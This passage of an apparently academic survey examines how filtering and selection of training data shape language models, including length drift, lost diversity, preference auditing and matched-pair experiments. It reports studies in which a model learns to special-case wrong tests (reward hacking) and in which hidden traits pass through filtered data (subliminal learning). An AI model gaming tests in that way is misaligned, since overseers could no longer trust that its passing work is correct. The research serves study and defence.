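The clearest change in larger models is in answer length. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) repeatedly trained a 7-billion-parameter model on preference pairs from its own latest answers. By the third round, the model's answers were about three times as long as GPT-4's, and its win rate was 12% after correcting for length, far below the uncorrected figure. Penalizing length during training largely prevented this growth. *AIPO* (2024) kept the total training data fixed and found that spreading it over more rounds improved performance but also made the model exploit length more.

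More recent methods have the same problem. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that answers from several iterative methods reached 2,400 to 3,300 tokens by the third round, while length-corrected win rates stopped improving. This resembles the later rounds of the four-cell example, in which quality has little room left to improve but style keeps changing. The resemblance is only partial, because methods that also learn from rejected answers can push a trait further than imitation does. The paper's own method splits the preference into several dimensions and keeps any one from dominating. Its answers stayed near 1,600 tokens, and it had the best length-corrected win rate in the comparison.

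Answers don't always get longer over repeated rounds. In *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing* (2025), a model that answers questions about images gave shorter answers with each round of training on its own output. The accepted answers came increasingly from easy questions rather than hard ones. If hard questions need longer answers, this shift would shorten the average answer without any preference for brevity. Ferbach's model can't predict such a shift because it treats all outputs as one pool and leaves out the prompts.

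Variety tends to fall, as the theory predicts. *Mind the Gap* (2024) had models with 7 to 72 billion parameters answer school math questions, judge their own answers and train on those they accepted. At first the accepted answers were more accurate than the candidates, but this advantage almost vanished within two or three rounds. The models became more likely to be right at least once in a few attempts, but less likely to be right at least once in many. They had probably rejected some rare right answers and settled on common wrong ones, so the filter stopped helping before the errors were gone. *Progress or Regress?* (2024) also found that accuracy on the first attempt rose over rounds of training while the variety of solutions and performance on unfamiliar problems declined.

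Retraining without selection need not make a model more confident. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) repeatedly trained a model on unfiltered samples of its own writing, showing it each sample once, and its outputs stayed just as varied for five rounds. Selecting the samples the model was most confident about worsened its overconfidence, though this result comes from a single run. Mixing in reference data overcorrected the model's confidence.

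Huang (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, also found that calibration error rose steadily as models improved their own answers over several rounds. Correcting the models' confidence after every round worked better than correcting it only once, before the first round or after the last.

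## What can pass through a filter that makes no mistakes?

Many of the problems so far arise because people misjudge answers or approve errors they had no chance to notice. More careful reviewers would avoid some of these problems. But other traits would get through even if the filter always applied its stated criterion correctly, because a model learns from the whole answer and the criterion covers only part of it.

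The generator can be a different model from the one being trained. Llama 2's smaller models, for example, learned from the largest one's answers. The accepted set then differs from what the model being trained would normally write by the trait shift plus any difference between the generator and that model. The difference between generator and trained model can be large even when they are the same model, if the developer gave the generator special instructions.

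### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

The simplest example is a filter that checks only the final answer. Suppose it judges every answer correctly, sound reasoning always gives the right answer, and unsound reasoning gives it 10% of the time. If a generator reasons soundly on 90% of its attempts at easy problems and 20% of its attempts at hard ones, only about 1% of the accepted solutions to the easy problems are unsound, compared with about 29% for the hard ones.

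In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) measured how often recent models reached right answers by guessing, searching through numbers or recalling a formula they should have derived. Such shortcuts made up 2.2% of solutions to common problems, 28.3% to problems at the level of science olympiads and 37.4% to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Depending on the frontier model, they accounted for 8.2% to 44.1% of the answers counted as correct.

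A panel of language models produced these rates, and Ren and colleagues call them lower bounds because the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that human experts had identified in a sample of 300 solutions. But the published figures also imply that about a third of the solutions the panel flagged were sound, according to the experts. The two kinds of error nearly cancelled out in that sample, so the rates are better read as rough estimates than as lower bounds.

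The definition of a shortcut is also broad. In one problem, the model had to find six consecutive primes with a given product. It estimated their size, tested nearby numbers and multiplied sequences until one matched. This counted as a shortcut because it avoided the intended number theory, but the multiplication proves the answer is right, and a developer might be happy to train on the solution.

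Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, instead checked whether each solution contained a false statement. Of 154 physics solutions with the right final answer, 24 (16%) did. This count includes solutions whose false statements did not affect the result.

Yeadon and colleagues also tested whether knowing the right answer helps a checker find bad reasoning. Eight language models looked for errors in the solutions, with and without a trusted answer. Having the answer raised the share of flawed solutions they caught by 30 percentage points when the solution's final answer was wrong, but made no detectable improvement when the final answer was right. The models seem to have compared answers more than they followed the reasoning. When the researchers told seven of the models that a solution's wrong answer was correct, the models flagged the solution 66 percentage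 points less often than when they had the true answer.

Even final answers are hard to check perfectly. While preparing its questions, the same team reviewed 99 from Humanity's Last Exam and found that 16 had reference answers that were wrong or physically impossible.

### Passing one check says little about another

A developer could add a second filter to check what the first one ignores. *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared two common filters on questions and answers that language models had written from contracts, medical abstracts and Wikipedia. A hallucination check compared each answer with its source passage. A reward filter scored the quality of the answer without seeing the source. Both filters used language models as judges.

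With the largest judge and the largest generator, passing one filter only slightly improved a sample's chances of passing the other. The hallucination check rejected 26% of all samples and 19% of those that passed the reward filter. The reward filter rejected 54% of all samples and 50% of those that passed the hallucination check.

Of the samples that failed the hallucination check, 68% also failed the reward filter, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues overstate the difference when they describe the two sets of rejected samples as largely disjoint. Their measure of overlap, which divides the number of samples both filters rejected by the number at least one rejected, was 0.28. But the reward filter rejected about twice as many samples as the hallucination check, so this measure could not have exceeded 0.48 even if every sample that failed the hallucination check had also failed the reward filter.

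Two filters used together can still miss faults that neither detects well. In the same setting, the pair caught 90% of the samples that the researchers had altered to contradict the source, but only 28% of those with planted faults in instruction quality.

### Learning to cheat from honest answers

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal and colleagues, 2025), every answer that passed the filter was acceptable, but the model still learned the behaviour that the filter had removed. The task was to write short programs. Each problem came with a few test cases, one of them wrong, so a program could pass them all only by including an exception for the wrong one. The researchers counted any such exception as a hack.

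The experiment had four steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini wrote solutions under an instruction to pass the tests even if this meant special-casing the incorrect ones. It produced hacks 28% of the time.
2. The researchers sampled ten solutions per problem to find honest ones, and used a language model to detect and remove hacks. They then inspected the data by hand and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed. This left 146 honest solutions, each with the reasoning that preceded it.
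3. They deleted the instruction to cheat from the prompts and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the solutions.
4. They tested the model on new problems of the same kind.

After training, the model hacked significantly more often than before. When the researchers left the instruction in the training prompts, training on the same solutions made it hack less. The increase therefore depended on pairing the solutions with a prompt that no longer asked for anything dishonest.

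Azarbal and colleagues attribute the effect to the reasoning. In its reasoning, the model mentioned the test cases in half of the accepted solutions, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and identified one as incorrect in 20%. In one example, it considered adding a condition to work around the incorrect test, then wrote a correct program. Fine-tuning covered the reasoning as well as the programs, so the model learned to consider hacking without being asked, and it sometimes did hack the tests on new problems.

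A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the model normally mentions tests in 10% of its reasoning, and in 60% when told to pass them at any cost. If filtering out hacks lowers this to 50%, the trait shift is −10 points, yet the training data still mentions tests 40 points more often than the model normally would. (Only the 50% comes from the experiment.)

The solutions may also have carried a hidden signal that only a closely related model could pick up. To test this, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same data. GPT-4o hacked more afterwards. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often at first, hacked less, but still more than when they trained with the original instruction in place. A hidden signal therefore can't be the whole explanation. Training on the programs without the reasoning would test this more directly. The researchers agreed that this test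 would be valuable but had not run it.

The researchers confirmed the effect only in this task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they say it is almost certainly not why frontier models cheat today. But developers sometimes use special instructions to get better candidates, then leave those instructions out in training. The experiment suggests that filtering the candidates won't remove everything the instructions added.

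### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues found a stranger case in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), where the accepted data had no visible connection to the trait. As Nief, Fu and colleagues describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a teacher model is instructed to love cats, then continues lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discards any answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers. A second model, the student, trains on the remaining answers without seeing the instruction. It then names cats more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

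The filter in this experiment is a simple format rule, which a program can apply without error. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), the rule removed 23% to 38% of the number data, and the original work also passed traits through code and written reasoning. A teacher with the trait differs in how often it writes each number and in what order, but no single list of numbers reveals the trait.

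Cloud and colleagues explained this by the starting point that teacher and student share. A simplified calculation shows the idea. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights, and let the trait change the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$. On the number prompts, this changes the teacher's outputs by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If the student takes one training step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights move by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own change is

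$$\Delta^{\top}\big(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\big)=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

So copying the teacher on any subject moves the student towards the teacher's weights. A student with different starting weights has a different $J$, so copying the teacher may not move it in that direction.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises two controls that fitted this account. Preferences didn't pass between models that started from different weights. Shuffling the numbers among the teacher's answers, which keeps every number but destroys their order, sharply reduced the effect in GPT-4.1 nano. If certain numbers were simply a code for cats, shuffling should have made little difference.

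### What later work confirmed and limited

Several teams have reproduced the effect, but it is less reliable than the first results suggested. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on using the same system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation, in training and testing. In one run, a student named wolves 50.4% of the time under the prompt it had trained with and 12.9% of the time with no prompt. In their tests, the effect also disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights instead of a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. Tang and colleagues did get the effect when training all the weights of a small model called Pythia, so it doesn't always require the add-on.

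The same team showed that transfer doesn't require a shared starting point either, though it is much rarer and weaker without one. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, only 19% did, typically by less than one point. Some of the strongest transfer between different models came after long training that had damaged the student's general ability.

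They also partly contradicted the shuffling result. They replaced every number in the training data with one drawn at random, preserving only how often the teacher used each number. This kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo, a larger family of models. The share of the signal that lies in these frequencies therefore seems to vary between models.

The same-model case is the relevant one for rejection-sampling fine-tuning because the generator and the model being trained usually start out identical. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* found that traits that reached the first student faded only slowly when the procedure was repeated with each student as the next teacher.

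### Choosing among acceptable answers

In these experiments the trait came from the generator. A filter can add a hidden trait of its own if several candidates meet the criterion and it picks one, as in best-of-n.

In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had an ordinary model write five lists of numbers for each prompt. A judge built from the same model picked the list that an instruction to love cats made most probable and rejected the one it made least probable. A student model that imitated the picks preferred cats only slightly more than one that imitated the rejects, a difference of 1.22 on the paper's scale. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on both picks and rejects, produced a difference of 13.34. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) found that a judge's scores alone could pass on its favourite animal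 during reinforcement learning. The effects were small, appeared in 17 of 46 usable settings, and were undetectable when the judge came from another model family.

Selection can also transfer a trait between model families when it has more varied text to choose from. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) used a small model to score 740,000 existing preference pairs by how well they fit an instruction to be sycophantic, and kept 25,000. Training on these made models from several families more sycophantic than training on a random selection did. All of these judges were language models with a planted preference, so the results don't show that human reviewers pass on hidden traits in the same way.

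### Where an auditor would have to look

The filter made no mistakes in either experiment, but an auditor who examined only its decisions could not have told what the model was about to learn. In the cheating experiment, the filter rejected hacks and accepted honest programs. In the number experiment, it rejected badly formatted lists. The auditor would also need to know which model wrote the candidates and under what instructions, and to compare the accepted answers with what the model being trained writes by default. The auditor could also train the model on a random sample of the candidates, because a trait that comes from the generator should appear without any selection.

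The accepted data can sometimes reveal a hidden trait directly. Hu and colleagues used the model that had written a set of accepted number lists to search for the system prompt that made those lists most probable. In 18 of 20 attempts, the recovered prompt named the teacher's favourite animal. The method worked even on data that had failed to change a student's preferences. But the researchers had built every dataset to contain a trait. The recovered prompts also sometimes included invented details, such as a digression about carbohydrates in a prompt about flattery.

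## How can accept and reject records reveal what the filter prefers?

An auditor can estimate a filter's preferences by comparing the candidates it accepted with the ones it rejected. Movva and colleagues developed a way to do this without deciding in advance which traits to look for, and applied it to seven datasets of preference pairs. They start by splitting the process that produces a record into three parts:

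$$\Pr(\text{prompt})\times\Pr(\text{candidates}\mid\text{prompt})\times\Pr(\text{choice}\mid\text{prompt, candidates}).$$

Accepted data depends on the people who write the prompts, the generator and the filter. Estimating the filter's effect requires the rejected candidates, because filters with opposite preferences can produce the same accepted set. Suppose 60% of accepted answers use bullet points. If 30% of all candidates did, the filter accepted bulleted answers at 3.5 times the rate of others. If 80% did, it accepted them at less than half the rate of others.

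Movva and colleagues call a trait a measurable preference if it differs between candidates, because people's choices could then show whether they favor or avoid it. They call it an expressed preference if it predicts which candidate people chose. Nobody can audit a filter for a trait that never varies among the candidates. For example, if every answer is polite, the records can't show a preference for politeness until a new generator writes some rude answers.

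The preferences that a dataset can reveal depend on how its candidate answers were generated, as PRISM and Community Alignment show. Participants in both were told to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differ mostly in style, tone and whether they engage with the question. For Community Alignment, a single model was instructed to write four answers to each prompt that express diverse values. Those answers differ more in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options, so choices between them reveal little about what annotators think of refusals. A developer can find such gaps before paying annotators by checking how the candidate answers differ.

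### Finding the traits

The method first turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Subtracting one answer's embedding from the other's summarizes how the two differ, but in numbers that people can't interpret.

To make it readable, Movva and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. Here it learns 32 directions, $d_1$ to $d_{32}$, and approximates each difference, apart from a constant, as

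$$e_A-e_B\approx\sum_{j=1}^{32}z_j\,d_j,$$

where $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the embeddings of the two answers. On average, only about four of the 32 numbers $z_j$ differ from zero for any pair. With so few numbers available, the network does best if each direction matches a difference that recurs in many pairs, such as one answer using more emojis. The sign of $z_j$ indicates which answer has more of that feature.

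GPT-5 then reads five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and describes what distinguishes the answers. It does this five times, with a different sample of pairs each time. To check the descriptions, GPT-5 mini reads 300 other pairs and judges which answer fits each description better. The researchers keep the description whose judgments correlate best with $z_j$, and drop the feature if that correlation isn't statistically significant. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features pass. When the researchers replaced the autoencoder with principal components, a standard way of summarising data, only 4.9 passed.

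The descriptions are still approximate, since the correlations averaged only 0.33. Movva and colleagues recommend treating the descriptions as a starting point and reading pairs with a range of values before drawing conclusions.

The last step finds out which features predict people's choices. For each feature, they fit a logistic regression,

$$P(A\text{ chosen})=\sigma(\alpha+\beta_j z_j+\gamma\,\ell),$$

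where $\ell$ is the difference in word count. A positive $\beta_j$ means that, at equal length, people tended to choose the answer with more of feature $j$. The regression controls for length but not for the other features, so $\beta_j$ can include the effect of any trait that usually accompanies feature $j$.

### How well the features predict choices

Movva and colleagues measured the predictions by their AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the probability that the model rated answer A's chances higher in a random pair where people chose A than in a random pair where they rejected it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

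| Dataset | 32 features | Full embeddings | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 |

On LMArena, the features predict votes almost as well as a reward model fine-tuned on the same data. On HH-RLHF they do much worse than the reward model, so an auditor who relied on them would miss most of what it learns from those choices. About 70% of that gap remains when the full embeddings replace the features, so adding features to the autoencoder wouldn't close it. The gap exists partly because the embeddings cover only the answers. Letting the regression use how each answer relates to its prompt raised the AUC on HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674.

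Embeddings are also unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct, and the researchers had removed questions with objectively correct answers. The method therefore can't show how much accuracy affects whether a filter accepts an answer.

A second check used 5,000 choices from Community Alignment that annotators had explained. A language model judged whether each explanation mentioned any of the four features most active in that pair. It found a match 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features, so the features often correspond to differences that people noticed. But a match counted even if the annotator's preference on that feature was the opposite of the predicted one, so this test supports the list of features more than the estimates of what people prefer.

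### One trait, opposite preferences

Movva and colleagues compared datasets by having GPT-5 mini judge, for 10,000 pairs of answers from each, which answer showed more of each of 12 traits. Answers that made a flippant joke instead of giving advice were more likely to be chosen on Reddit and LMArena, but less likely in HH-RLHF. LMArena's voters strongly favoured an informal, expressive tone. In PRISM, that tone made an answer less likely to be chosen, and its effect was the largest of any trait.

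*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) found a similar contrast with a different method, which tests a fixed list of traits. PRISM's participants preferred more polite and less casual language than LMArena's voters did.

The two groups judged different candidates for different prompts, so these conflicts don't prove that their tastes differ. Someone who enjoys a joke under a Reddit post might dislike the same joke in answer to a question about religion.

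A better way to compare people is to have them judge the same pairs. In MultiPref, a dataset that *Feedback Forensics* also analyses, two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo judged each of 10,000 pairs, with many different people filling the human roles. Findeis and colleagues calculated the strength of each preference by taking the number of pairs in which the answer with more of a trait won, subtracting the number in which it lost, and dividing the result by the total number of pairs. The preference for wordier answers had a strength of 0.30 and 0.32 in the two sets of expert judgments, 0.37 in both non-expert sets and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo.

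The groups favoured the same main traits and differed only in how strongly they favoured them. This suggests that some of the conflicts between datasets come from differences in their prompts and candidate responses. However, MultiPref's annotators may also be more alike than Reddit users and PRISM participants are. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and AI judges rely on simpler rules than experts do.

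### When a correlation misleads

In Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 percentage points, one of the largest effects in the dataset. Since 75% of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left, this effect may not mean that they dislike environmentalism.

The examples suggest another explanation. One user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the rejected answer recommended renting or thrift shopping. Another asked for help building a first website, and the rejected answer began with the environmental impact of web hosting. People probably rejected these answers for bringing up a topic the user hadn't asked about. The instruction to express diverse values may well have led the generator to bring up these topics, in which case the apparent preference partly reflects how the developers produced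 the candidates.

Irrelevance may not explain the whole effect, because its size varied with the annotators' politics and country. One way to check is to add a term for whether the prompt concerns the topic:

$$P(A\text{ chosen})=\sigma(\alpha+\beta z+\delta\,r z+\gamma\,\ell).$$

Here $z$ measures how much more answer A emphasises sustainability, and $r$ is 1 for prompts where the topic is relevant and 0 otherwise. The effect is $\beta$ on irrelevant prompts and $\beta+\delta$ on relevant ones. If reviewers rejected answers because the topic was irrelevant, $\beta$ should be negative and $\beta+\delta$ close to zero or positive. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) builds such conditions into the search for features, which can uncover a preference that exists only on some prompts. Neither approach helps if the data contain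 hardly any relevant prompts.

Researchers can also ask the people who made the choices to check what a model infers from them. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) reports two experiments, one on moral dilemmas with 450 people and one on films with 449. Participants chose between two options, then saw plain-language statements of what a model would infer from their choice. They could confirm, remove or change these inferences, and the model used the corrections as a starting estimate of their preferences. Limiting the model to a few named dimensions improved its predictions of choices it hadn't seen, and participants' corrections could improve them further.

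This may work less well for chatbot answers, where the named dimensions covered only 6% of the variation between options, compared with 14% to 17% for dilemmas, films and wines. People also often struggle to explain their own choices accurately.

A misleading correlation can still be a useful warning, because a model can learn it regardless of what the annotators meant by their choices. A reward model trained on Community Alignment might penalise sustainability on prompts where it matters, such as a question about reducing a factory's emissions.

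### Changing the labels to test a diagnosis

LMArena's votes penalise even justified refusals. The small reward model trained on them got 8.9% of RewardBench 2's safety questions right, compared with 25% for guessing. To test whether particular votes caused the low score, Movva and colleagues found the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, swapped the chosen and rejected answers, and retrained the model.

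Safety accuracy rose to 46.2%. Accuracy on the other parts of the test, including math and instruction following, stayed within the original model's margin of error. This is stronger evidence than a regression because the researchers changed the labels and measured the change in the reward model. But they didn't train a chat model, so the experiment doesn't show how much safer a chatbot would become. They also compared relabelling only with leaving the votes unchanged, so a simpler search for refusals might have worked as well.

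Relabelling can also reward needless caution if some of the 1,000 pairs include needless refusals, so a developer should read a sample before swapping the labels.

The same votes affect LMArena's rankings. After relabelling, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 rating points, and 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50. A model with a 112-point lead would be expected to win about two thirds of its comparisons, so a small set of votes can change which models appear best.

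### Asking a language model for the principles

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, take a more direct approach and have a language model propose reasons for people's choices. The name refers to Constitutional AI, in which developers write principles for a model to follow when it judges answers. The inverse method works backwards from judgments to principles:

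1. Show a language model a pair and the choice, and ask for principles that could explain it, such as "select the more polite output". Repeat this for many pairs.
2. Group similar principles and keep one from each group.
3. Have the model apply each principle to every pair, either voting for an answer or marking the principle as irrelevant.
4. Drop principles that seldom apply or don't help to predict the choices, and rank the others by correct votes minus incorrect ones.

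The highest-ranked principles form a constitution. To test it, a language model uses the constitution to predict choices in new pairs.

Language models can already predict many human preferences, which makes this test hard to interpret. On AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs, GPT-4o predicted people's choices about equally well with and without a constitution. The researchers therefore reversed the labels, so that the rejected answer counted as the chosen one. Given a constitution derived from half of the reversed pairs, GPT-4o matched the reversed labels on 61% of the other half, compared with 34% without one. The constitution's principles must have contained information about the choices, because GPT-4o's default choices matched the reversed labels less often than chance.

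Movva and colleagues compared the ten leading features from Inverse Constitutional AI with the ten from their own autoencoder method on each of five datasets. In separate regressions for each method and dataset, 43 of the autoencoder's 50 features significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of 50 for Inverse Constitutional AI. Inverse Constitutional AI tended to produce broader principles, such as answering with specifics, and missed the LMArena preference for unsafe answers. But when a regression included both methods' features for the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, eight of its ten principles remained significant, compared with four of the autoencoder's ten features. The methods therefore find partly different preferences, and an auditor could reasonably use both.

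The constitutions in that comparison also did not capture LMArena's preference for formatted answers, possibly because the comparison used only ten principles per dataset. In a separate search, Findeis and colleagues generated 400 principles and picked out possible biases by hand. On LMArena, a principle favouring numbered lists matched the recorded preference in 62.3% of the pairs where it applied.

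A list of principles doesn't specify what to do when they conflict. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) applied the same principles in two ways. Either a language model read the whole list and chose an answer, or the answer was decided by a majority vote across the principles. The two procedures agreed on only 73% of pairs. The language model predicted people's choices more accurately (64.5% versus 60.7%), possibly because it filled gaps in the principles with its own preferences.

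The team then discarded weak principles early and rewrote borderline ones, using examples where those principles had succeeded and failed. Agreement rose to 78%, and the majority vote's accuracy rose to 64.6%, close to the language model's 65.5%. The vote is useful for auditing because anyone can see which principles produced a majority.

The results also depend on which language model is used. When two models both rated a principle relevant, they agreed on which answer it favoured about 73% of the time, compared with 80.5% for repeated runs of the same model. An auditor should therefore repeat the analysis with a second model before attributing a preference to the filter.

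### From pairs to single decisions

Many filters accept or reject one candidate at a time. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the autoencoder method for single labeled texts, such as headlines labeled with how many readers clicked on them. This version trains the autoencoder on the texts' embeddings instead of on differences between embeddings, then uses a regression that sets most coefficients to zero to select the features that best predict the label. On three real datasets, 45 of the 60 features it proposed were significant, compared with at most 24 for the other methods tested. An auditor could use the same procedure with "accepted" or "rejected" as the label.

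The main difficulty is that some prompts are easier than others, which can make a filter that ignores length seem to prefer short answers. Comparing answers to the same prompt avoids this. Suppose the chance of accepting a candidate is $\sigma(\alpha_p+\beta z)$, where $\alpha_p$ reflects how easily answers to prompt $p$ pass. If the filter accepted exactly one of two candidates for that prompt, the chance that it was A is

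$$\frac{e^{\alpha_p+\beta z_A}}{e^{\alpha_p+\beta z_A}+e^{\alpha_p+\beta z_B}}=\sigma\big(\beta(z_A-z_B)\big).$$

When an accepted candidate is compared with a rejected one for the same prompt, the prompt's difficulty cancels out, leaving the same kind of formula as for a preference pair. An auditor can therefore pair candidates this way and use the pairwise method. Movva and colleagues' Reddit data came from a similar conversion. Reddit users vote on individual comments, and the researchers paired comments on the same post if the preferred one had at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the other.

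Matching accepted and rejected answers to the same prompt can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Five accepted and five rejected answers yield 25 pairs, but they come from only ten decisions, so the auditor should calculate uncertainty across prompts rather than pairs. Matching also leaves out prompts whose candidates all passed or all failed. Those prompts still affect the mix of training data, so the auditor should track their acceptance rates separately. If the generator wrote only one candidate per prompt, matching is impossible, and the auditor has to control for the prompts' subject and difficulty instead.

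When an auditor already suspects that a filter favours a trait, comparing outputs for the same prompt with and without that trait may be enough. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why several ChatGPT models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. The company compared outputs for the same task with and without those words, and found that a reward for a "Nerdy" personality favoured outputs with them in 76.2% of the datasets it audited. That reward was used in training, but the same comparison would work on people's accept and reject decisions.

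### Differences between raters

Reviewers also differ in how often they accept answers. Suppose one reviewer accepts 80% of answers and mostly sees short ones, while another accepts 40% and mostly sees long ones. Even if neither cares about length, their combined records will make the filter look biased against long answers. Assigning answers to reviewers at random prevents this. If that isn't possible, the auditor can match accepted answers with rejected ones from the same reviewer.

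Reviewers may also want different things, and an average can hide this. If the records identify who made each choice, the regression can give each annotator $a$ a separate coefficient for feature $j$:

$$\beta_{j,a}\sim N(\beta_j,\tau_j^2).$$

Here $\beta_j$ is the average preference and $\tau_j$ is how much it varies between people. Movva and colleagues fit a regression for each annotator, then combine the results to separate real differences between annotators from the noise in each estimate. In Community Alignment, the preference for paragraphs over lists averaged −0.37, with a standard deviation of 0.42. Those values are consistent with the estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs. Every other feature varied at most about half as much. The preference for paragraphs also differed by age, gender and education.

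These estimates need many choices from each person. Findeis and colleagues derived personal constitutions for two LMArena users from only nine and twelve choices. Each constitution improved predictions of that user's choices and didn't transfer well to the other user, but the researchers tested the constitutions on the same choices they had used to write them. With so little data, a principle can fit by accident. If 400 unrelated principles each had an even chance of being right on each choice, there would be a 54% chance that at least one matched all nine. Testing the principles on choices that weren't used to find them would catch many of these accidents, but with only nine choices from a user, researchers can set few aside for testing.

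## Which experiments separate the filter from the generator?

Records of accepted and rejected answers contain only the combinations of traits that a generator happened to write. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where this matters. In a sample of 2,500 preference pairs from a collection used to train many reward models, when only one answer in a pair used technical jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. The researchers then showed people two versions of the same answer, one with jargon and one in plain language, and the majority preferred the jargon version in only 20.9% of pairs.

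Suppose reviewers dislike jargon, with an effect of $\beta$, but like expertise, with an effect of $\gamma$, and each unit of jargon comes with $\delta$ units of expertise. A linear regression on the records that leaves out expertise will estimate the effect of jargon as

$$\beta+\gamma\delta,$$

which can be positive even though $\beta$ is negative. Adding expertise to the regression would fix this, but only if the auditor thought to measure it. The value of $\delta$ also depends on the generator. If a new generator used jargon to cover for ignorance, the estimate would change although the reviewers had not.

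Hidden expertise may explain only part of the reversal. The people who judged the matched versions weren't those who made the recorded choices, and the added jargon was heavy. In one example, a plain remark about healthy blood pressure became a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis".

### Changing one trait at a time

A matched pair is two versions of one answer that differ, as far as possible, in a single trait. Hosking and colleagues varied assertiveness by instructing the generator, which also changed how often it refused. Editing a finished answer gives more control. Bharadwaj and colleagues made their pairs in four steps:

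1. A language model answers a question.
2. The model rewrites the answer to add the trait.
3. The model rewrites the new version to take the trait out again.
4. Judges compare the versions from steps 2 and 3.

Both versions have then been through the rewriter, so its habits are less likely to favour one of them.

The researchers made 100 pairs for each of five traits: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. Three people and four reward models judged each pair. On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. They preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. The reward models preferred the version with jargon in 47.5% of pairs, and their preferences on list formatting were close to people's. Three commercial language models, used as judges, picked the more agreeable version about 75% to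 85% of the time, while people picked it about half the time.

Some of that 39.4% is noise in the human votes. The published agreement rates imply that the three raters were unanimous on about 16% of the length pairs and 22% of the agreement pairs, below the 25% expected from coin tosses. Even a perfect judge would often disagree with the majority vote on these pairs. Raters were unanimous more often on vagueness, but those raters were the researchers themselves.

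To correct the reward models, the team fine-tuned them on 500 to 1,000 modified training pairs per trait. Neither answer in the original pairs had the trait, and the team added it to the rejected one. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general test of reward models barely changed. Nearly all of the improvement came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by 22.7 points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.0. These were the only traits for which the 95% interval for the change excluded zero. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreeable answers, though both rises could be due to chance. Because the added trait is always in the rejected answer, this method can train a reward model to penalize something people want. The team didn't train a generator with the corrected models.

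Matched pairs don't isolate a trait if the rewriter also changes something else. In the paper's example of vagueness, the vague version is a list of labelled topics and the specific version is prose, so the two also differ in layout. The instruction printed for removing list formatting is an instruction to remove flattery. That may be a printing error, but if the team used it, the list pairs didn't isolate list formatting. An auditor should measure several other traits in both versions before showing them to anyone.

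An experiment can also set two traits, such as correctness and typicality, against each other. In *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026) paired a correct but unusual picture with a typical one that contained an error. For a prompt that called for an animal beside a pond with a single small branch behind it, the correct picture showed a cockroach and one branch, while the other showed a cat and an incorrectly drawn branch. A majority of human judges chose the correct picture in 91% of animal pairs, 86% of pairs showing people and 82% of object pairs. PickScore, a program trained on people's choices between pictures, chose it only 31% to 34% of the time.

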